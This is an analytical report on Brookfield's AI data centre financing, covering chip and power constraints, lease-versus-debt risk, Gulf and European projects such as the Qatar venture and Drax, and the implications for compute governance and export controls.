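As long as memory or silicon limits the world's supply of AI chips, another site with electricity mainly changes where the chips go and adds little to total AI compute. Brookfield acknowledges the shortages of GPUs, memory and cooling parts, but says its long relationships with suppliers help it to get them. Nvidia's stake in its fund may help too. This access is a good reason for a client to choose Brookfield, but it leaves fewer chips for other buyers.

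Equipment for generating and distributing power is also scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. A data centre that makes its own electricity from gas needs generators with 30 to 70% more capacity than its demand, because it has no grid to supply backup when a generator breaks down or the load jumps. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster at scale. Bloom's fuel cells avoid the queue for turbines, which is an advantage for Brookfield, but the gas plants planned for the Kentucky campus do not. The IEA expects power per server rack to rise another fourfold by 2027, which will strain the makers of transformers and power electronics, some of whom depend on materials from a few producers, notably in China. Skilled labour is probably scarce too, since developers can't train electricians quickly, but there is less evidence for this.

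Money helps least with getting permits and local support. Planning offices are struggling with a surge in applications, and communities increasingly oppose data centres over electricity prices and the environment.

#### Epoch AI on the limits to training

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether limits on power, chips and data, or delays in moving information between chips, would stop training runs from growing. The Decoder reported that power and chip production looked like the biggest obstacles. A run with a local power supply could draw 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and manufacturers could make enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29 operations, about 45,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

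Epoch AI is more confident about power in its later work. Its joint study with EPRI projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, and at the upper end a developer would probably have to link several sites. *AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published in September 2025, concludes that growth can continue to the end of the decade. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy. In a November 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and expects the trend to continue through 2030.

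Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, that run has to last longer or use double the share of the world's chips every year. There is some room for this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of AI compute in 2025, but it can't continue indefinitely.

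Electricity has not stopped the biggest sites from growing. Since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Some take much longer, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time for Meta's Hyperion site at four to five years. Chips and memory seem to limit the world's total AI compute more tightly than electricity in 2026, while access to electricity determines where they can be used, and by which companies.

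### Contracts that end before the loans do

In its white paper, Brookfield sees "little risk of overbuilding", arguing that even much lower forecasts leave demand far above planned capacity. However, different parts of a site have to earn their money back over very different periods. Brookfield's chip contracts last four or five years, but buildings and power plants need decades. In Anthropic's deals, the chips are on a five-year lease, while the building at one of the sites meant to house them has a ten-year lease with two optional five-year extensions.

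Suppose a company builds a 100 MW site with its own power supply for $1.5 billion, not counting chips. It puts in $300 million, borrows $1.2 billion at 7% over 20 years, and repays $113 million a year. Its only customer signs for five years at a rent of $147 million after running costs, then leaves. The debt still outstanding is

B = L × (1 − (1 + r)^−(n − t)) / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where L is the original loan, r the interest rate, n the length of the loan and t the years already paid. It comes to about $1.03 billion. A quarter of the loan's life has passed and the company still owes 86% of the money, because the early payments are mostly interest. The owners have received $170 million, a little over half of what they put in. Each empty year now costs them $113 million. If a new tenant pays 40% less than the old one, they fall short by $25 million a year.

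A ten-year lease would have brought the debt down to about $800 million. To clear it within five years, the company would have had to repay $293 million a year, more than two and a half times as much. Connor Teskey's rule that the first contract must return Brookfield's capital is therefore believable for chips, but buildings and power plants need a much longer contract to meet it. Brookfield says it often pairs chip contracts with long leases on the data centre. Where it does, most of the mismatch disappears, but a customer such as Anthropic, which has existed only since 2021, could still fail during the lease.

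The departing customer would leave behind a power connection, which may be worth more than the chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, new chips would do over five times as much work with the same electricity after five years, so a new tenant would probably want the site but bring its own hardware. It might also need different cooling, since the power of Nvidia's racks is rising from 120 kilowatts to 600 within two years, according to figures Brookfield reproduces. Brookfield plans for this by using modular designs that it can upgrade, though the upgrades still cost money.

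#### How likely a glut is

The best evidence for Brookfield's view comes from Epoch AI, which modelled how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran one large open model. It estimated that in late 2025 they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests, and that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. It put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, a shortage is close or has already begun.

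The demand side of this comparison is uncertain because its growth rate comes partly from Google's token counts. Those counts cover services that people don't pay for by the token, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. Supply has also picked up, with Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 showing capacity for agent-style work growing 4.6-fold in a year. That is still well short of tenfold, so a general glut in 2027 looks unlikely.

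Sceptics look at revenue instead. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) finds that the four largest spenders' plans imply capital spending growth of 80% in 2026, against revenue growth of 15.5%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the revenue includes advertising and online shopping, which are much larger than the new AI business. A 2025 estimate by the consultancy Bain, cited in Quartz's *The AI boom will require $7 trillion in global investment, Brookfield says*, is more relevant. Bain calculated that AI companies would need about $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for their computing power, and would fall $800 billion short. AI revenue has since grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI.

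None of this extends to 2031, when a five-year contract signed in 2026 runs out. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, explains why in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026): small differences in monthly growth compound, so the range of outcomes is very wide after a year or two. A company that grows 8% a month is about six times as large after two years, and one that grows 10% is nearly ten times as large. A buyer that plans for 10% growth but gets 8% ends up paying for over 50% more capacity than it needs. Brookfield's claim of little risk is fair for the next year or two, but its buildings and power plants depend on demand well beyond that.

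Households as well as investors could bear the cost of overbuilding. Data centres take less time to build than power plants and transmission lines, and their developers often request larger grid connections than they need at first. The IEA warns that if utilities build for demand that never comes, electricity prices could rise in some places.

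## State-backed data centres in the Gulf and Europe, and the governance of compute

Governments may accept a risk of overbuilding that private lenders would not, because they want AI data centres for reasons besides profit. In its white paper, Brookfield attributes their interest to commerce and national security, and expects a general retreat from globalisation to speed up investment within each region. It quotes Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, who said in February 2025 that Canada couldn't rely on foreign suppliers for AI. This goal is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a government sponsors or controls to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers.

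Brookfield offers these governments capital and long experience running power plants and data centres. It also expects to benefit, and tells investors that companies that share a government's aims may get public money and easier regulation. The arrangement only partly reduces the host country's dependence on foreign companies, since the landlord is foreign and the chips are usually American. The country mainly gains a data centre in its own territory and subject to its own laws.

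### Qatar's joint venture

Brookfield's main partner in the Gulf is Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority. In December 2025 the two companies announced a $20 billion joint venture to build AI data centres in Qatar and selected other countries. Brookfield (2025) said it and its partners planned to invest through the new AI fund, so the $20 billion is part of the $100 billion programme. At Brookfield's cost estimates, $20 billion would pay for about 0.5 GW of data centre capacity, including chips, or roughly 200,000 GPUs.

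Qatar also needs American permission to import the most advanced chips. On 23 November 2026 the US agreed to authorise up to 300,000 of these chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qai can receive up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. At 2.5 kilowatts a chip, the full allowance would need about 750 MW of power.

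Qai's share is about half of what the joint venture could afford. It is unclear whether a Brookfield site could use the larger allowance, because Brookfield Asset Management has its headquarters in New York but Radiant, its GPU cloud company, is based in Britain.

Qai is already installing GPUs with MEEZA, a Qatari data-centre operator, as Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported in October. Brookfield plans to open an office in Doha, according to La República's *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026). Neither step means that the joint venture is operating a data centre.

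### The war and the larger Gulf projects

Qatar's plans are small compared with its neighbours'. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were together aiming for 8 to 10 GW of AI compute before the war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, by Joseph Farsakh. A 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the local AI company G42 leads with American partners, accounted for at least half of that. The campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster. Its first 200 MW, 4% of the planned campus, was due to open in 2026.

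Humain, owned by the Public Investment Fund, is the largest developer in Saudi Arabia. Nvidia was to supply it with up to 600,000 GPUs, enough to fill about 1.5 GW of capacity, but Humain's recent steps are much smaller. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October it invited bids to build a 100 MW site in Riyadh for about $1 billion. The same month, it added 84 MW to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, writes that Humain is seeking billions in outside capital and could struggle to find customers.

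In March 2026, the month after the war began, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the UAE now seems likely to spread the rest of its campus over several locations and may put some buildings underground. Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead with extra protection, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

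Analysts disagree about how much lasting damage the war did. Farsakh asks how a company's board could approve a ten-year project within range of missiles, and expects Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that commentators were wrong to declare those plans finished. Events since then mostly support Soliman, because Humain is still inviting bids and Brookfield confirmed that its Qatari venture would proceed. But air defences, backup power and blast-resistant concrete will make Gulf sites more expensive, and insurance may too.

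The war also seems to have helped the UAE get chips. In July 2026, the US eased chip exports to the country, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). The decision followed the UAE's active help in the American military campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). The UAE had earlier agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. The US is evidently using chip licences to reward allies as well as to keep chips secure.

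### France, Sweden and the EU's own plans

Brookfield's largest European commitment is €20 billion in France, announced in February 2025. The first site, E-Valley in the north of the country, would start with at least 300 MW and grow to up to 1 GW, at a cost of more than €10 billion. Brookfield planned to start construction in 2026. E-Valley and two other sites nearby would form a cluster of more than 2 GW.

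These figures come to roughly €10 million per megawatt, close to what Brookfield says a data centre costs without chips, so the French total probably excludes them. In Sweden, Brookfield plans to invest up to $10 billion, mainly in a site at Strängnäs that would take ten years to build. That would pay for about 1 GW of data centres without chips, or 250 MW with them.

When the European Commission launched the EU's own programme in early 2025, it planned a €20 billion fund to support four "gigafactories" for training advanced models, each with about 100,000 chips. Together they would need around 1 GW, as much as Brookfield hopes to reach at E-Valley alone, and would hold only a third more chips than the US has agreed to license for Qatar.

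### Drax

Brookfield's newest project brings Qatari money to Britain. In November 2026, Drax signed an agreement with Brookfield and Radiant to develop an AI data centre at its wood-pellet power station in North Yorkshire, the largest power station in the country. *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first phase would cost £2.5 billion, funded through the joint venture with Qai. *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (The Peninsula, 2026) calls the Drax project a major initiative of that venture. The same money could therefore be counted three times, in Drax's £2.5 billion, the venture's $20 billion and Brookfield's $100 billion.

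The site's main attraction is about 4 GW of grid access, well above the 2.6 GW that the power station can now generate. However, much of that access is for exporting electricity, and drawing power from the grid needs separate permission. Drax's *Enabling the UK's digital future* says the first phase still needs network approvals, among other things.

Drax plans to build in three phases:

| Phase | Capacity | Timing | Electricity |
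|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 100 MW | From early 2028 | Public grid |
| 2 | Up to 500 MW | 2028 to 2031 | Drax's own generators |
| 3 | More than 1 GW in total | After 2031 | Not settled |

The first phase also needs planning permission, a final investment decision from each partner and an anchor tenant. Radiant will look for the tenant before construction starts, in keeping with Brookfield's rule against building without a customer. The date has already slipped. In December 2025 Drax thought a 100 MW data centre could be running by 2027, according to Data Centre Review's *Drax outlines 100MW data centre plan at Selby power station* (2025).

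The second phase depends on the British government. Drax will receive a public subsidy for its electricity from April 2027 to March 2031. The subsidy contract allows it to request permission to send up to 500 MW to a data centre. Ministers and the Low Carbon Contracts Company, the state-owned body that manages such subsidies, would assess the request on value for consumers, energy security and sustainability.

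Brookfield estimates that the whole project could cost more than £20 billion ($26.8 billion), including chips. That is about a third less than its usual figures imply for 1 GW, so the estimate may be too low or may exclude some chips that tenants would buy. The estimate also exceeds the size of the entire joint venture with Qai, so the later phases would need other investors. The first phase is far easier to finance, but it would supply less than 2% of the 6 GW of data centres that Britain wants by 2030.

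#### Who would control the site

Drax says the project would strengthen Britain's "sovereign AI capability". Suppose an American AI company rents the first phase. The partners haven't published their contracts, so what follows is inferred from how such deals usually work.

The tenant would have most day-to-day control, because it would choose which models to train or run. Radiant would know who the tenant was, how many chips it had and how much electricity they used, but would not normally see what the tenant ran on them. Radiant could cut off a tenant that broke the contract. If the joint venture owned the chips, Brookfield and Qai could choose the next tenant, but would have little say over a tenant that paid on time. Drax would control the land and, from the second phase, the electricity supply, but it would probably break its own contract if it switched off a customer.

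Britain would have the strongest legal powers. It can refuse permission before construction and change the law afterwards, and the owners can't move a power station to another country. US influence would be slower. The US can't easily recall chips that are already in Yorkshire, but within a few years the site would need new ones to stay competitive.

A government can have legal authority over a data centre without knowing what happens inside it. Farsakh writes that the Amazon infrastructure used by Gulf banks and civil services was also processing targeting data for American military operations. If so, hosting the data centres gave Gulf states little control over their use and made those states targets. Britain could require the operator at Drax to report on large workloads, but it would have to make that requirement explicit.

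### Why governments might regulate compute

Compute governance means overseeing AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting the chips and data centres it needs. The standard account, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, compares compute with AI's other main ingredients, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but compute has four properties that make it easier to govern.

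- **Detectable:** training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, which need large buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity.
- **Excludable:** chips are physical goods, so a supplier or a government can keep them from a particular user.
- **Quantifiable:** regulators can count chips and estimate how many operations they perform.
- **Concentrated supply:** a handful of companies design and make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

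Governments could use these properties to see who is developing powerful AI, direct compute towards uses they favour, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also warn that such measures can invade privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing.

The war has since shown that a gigawatt of computing is hard to hide from a determined government. The location of Stargate UAE wasn't publicly known, yet in April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a map purporting to show it, and two of Reuters' sources confirmed that the site was near an air base Iran had been attacking. The UAE's response would make its later sites smaller, more scattered and partly buried, so protecting data centres from missiles may also make them harder to inspect.

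### The case that outside finance makes oversight easier

A project that borrows has to show its lenders the site, the power contract and the tenant, whereas a company that builds with its own cash has to explain its plans to few outsiders. If chips serve as collateral, lenders also need to know their number and location. Because Brookfield refuses to build without a customer, a regulator could ask about the tenant before most of the money was spent.

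In a related proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues suggest that companies which rent out compute could verify their customers, keep records of large-scale use and help to enforce the law. Radiant would be well placed to do this. Extending the idea to lenders and landlords is an inference, but there is a precedent in project finance. Since 2003, many banks have applied the Equator Principles, a common set of environmental and social standards, to the large projects they fund. A loan agreement could similarly require customer checks and incident reports.

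The American deal with Qatar already contains something similar. It sets requirements for physical security, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is to monitor compliance. Remote access matters because a company can rent chips in Doha without taking them out of Qatar.

A lender mainly wants to know whether the tenant will pay, so it has little motive to ask awkward questions about AI safety, and it may lose the deal to a competitor if it does. With Apollo, Blackstone and BlackRock all competing to finance AI compute, voluntary checks would probably stay weak. A law requiring every lender to make these checks would remove the competitive disadvantage, at least within one country.

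### The case that it makes oversight harder

Brookfield is planning or building AI data centres in the US, Qatar, France, Sweden, Britain and South Korea, and each country has its own regulators. An AI developer that finds one country's rules too strict could rent capacity in another. The problem is partly an old one, since cloud companies have long worked across borders, but investors who need no home market may make it worse.

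The concentrated supply of chips is supposed to limit this, because the US can set conditions wherever they go. In practice, those conditions depend heavily on location. Under the export controls expanded in October 2023, advanced chips bound for Britain generally need no licence unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The joint venture could therefore put chips in Yorkshire without the licence it would need in Doha, even though the Qatari owner is the same. This is lawful and probably harmless.

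Another concern is inference, which Brookfield expects to dominate demand for AI compute. Most compute rules look at training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. On the assumptions used earlier for a 1 GW site, the first phase at Drax could hold 40,000 GPUs and would reach that total in

t = 10^25 / (40,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds,

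or about three days. The threshold is thus low enough to catch training at quite modest sites. But the same chips could run a finished model for years without adding anything to the total that regulators count.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that thresholds based on training compute could stop working as the basis of AI governance if developers improve models mainly by giving them more compute when they answer. He adds that this would reduce the need for very large data centres, since inference can run in many places. That would weaken the case for oversight based on large, visible sites, although the largest training runs still depend on them.

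#### Debt and the cost of slowing down

Borrowing could also make governments reluctant to slow AI development. If lenders supplied £2 billion of the £2.5 billion for the first phase at Drax, at 7% interest, the interest would be £140 million a year. During a six-month shutdown, the borrower would still owe £70 million in interest while the chips lost value. Similar losses across the industry would reach the insurers and pension funds that increasingly finance AI, and all of them would object to a government considering a pause. This is also an inference, though it follows directly from the contracts.

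Under a take-or-pay contract, a limit on large training runs needn't stop the rent, and the tenant could use the chips for inference instead. In a complete shutdown, who loses money would depend on whether the contract excuses the tenant from paying when a government forbids it to operate. If it does, the owners and lenders lose money and have reason to oppose the order. Otherwise, the AI company must keep paying and could fail. Governments that sponsor data centres could settle this in advance by requiring contracts to say who pays during a pause.

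### Rules that reach an owner or lender

American export controls reach furthest into the finance of AI compute. They apply to anyone who exports advanced chips, ships them on to another country or, in many cases, transfers them within a country. They also forbid anyone to finance, store or service controlled goods if they know of a violation. A bank or landlord is therefore liable if it knowingly helps with a violation, but has no general duty to find out what a tenant is computing. A lender that repossessed chips in Qatar might need American permission to sell them elsewhere, which would lower their value as collateral.

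The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that provide them, and mostly doesn't cover data centre owners or lenders. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect the physical infrastructure as well as the model, so a tenant at E-Valley might write security requirements into its lease. A landlord that only supplies a building and electricity would have no such duty. Separate EU energy rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year, but those reports don't cover customers or training runs.

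In the US, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told companies that owned computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report their location and size. The first phase at Drax would be right at that threshold if it were in the US, and the Kentucky campus would be at about 18 times the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Biden administration had also proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but it left office without finalizing the rule.

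The US government has since relied more on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Brookfield is not part of the agreement, but some of these companies could become its tenants, and their auditors could then examine work done in its data centres.
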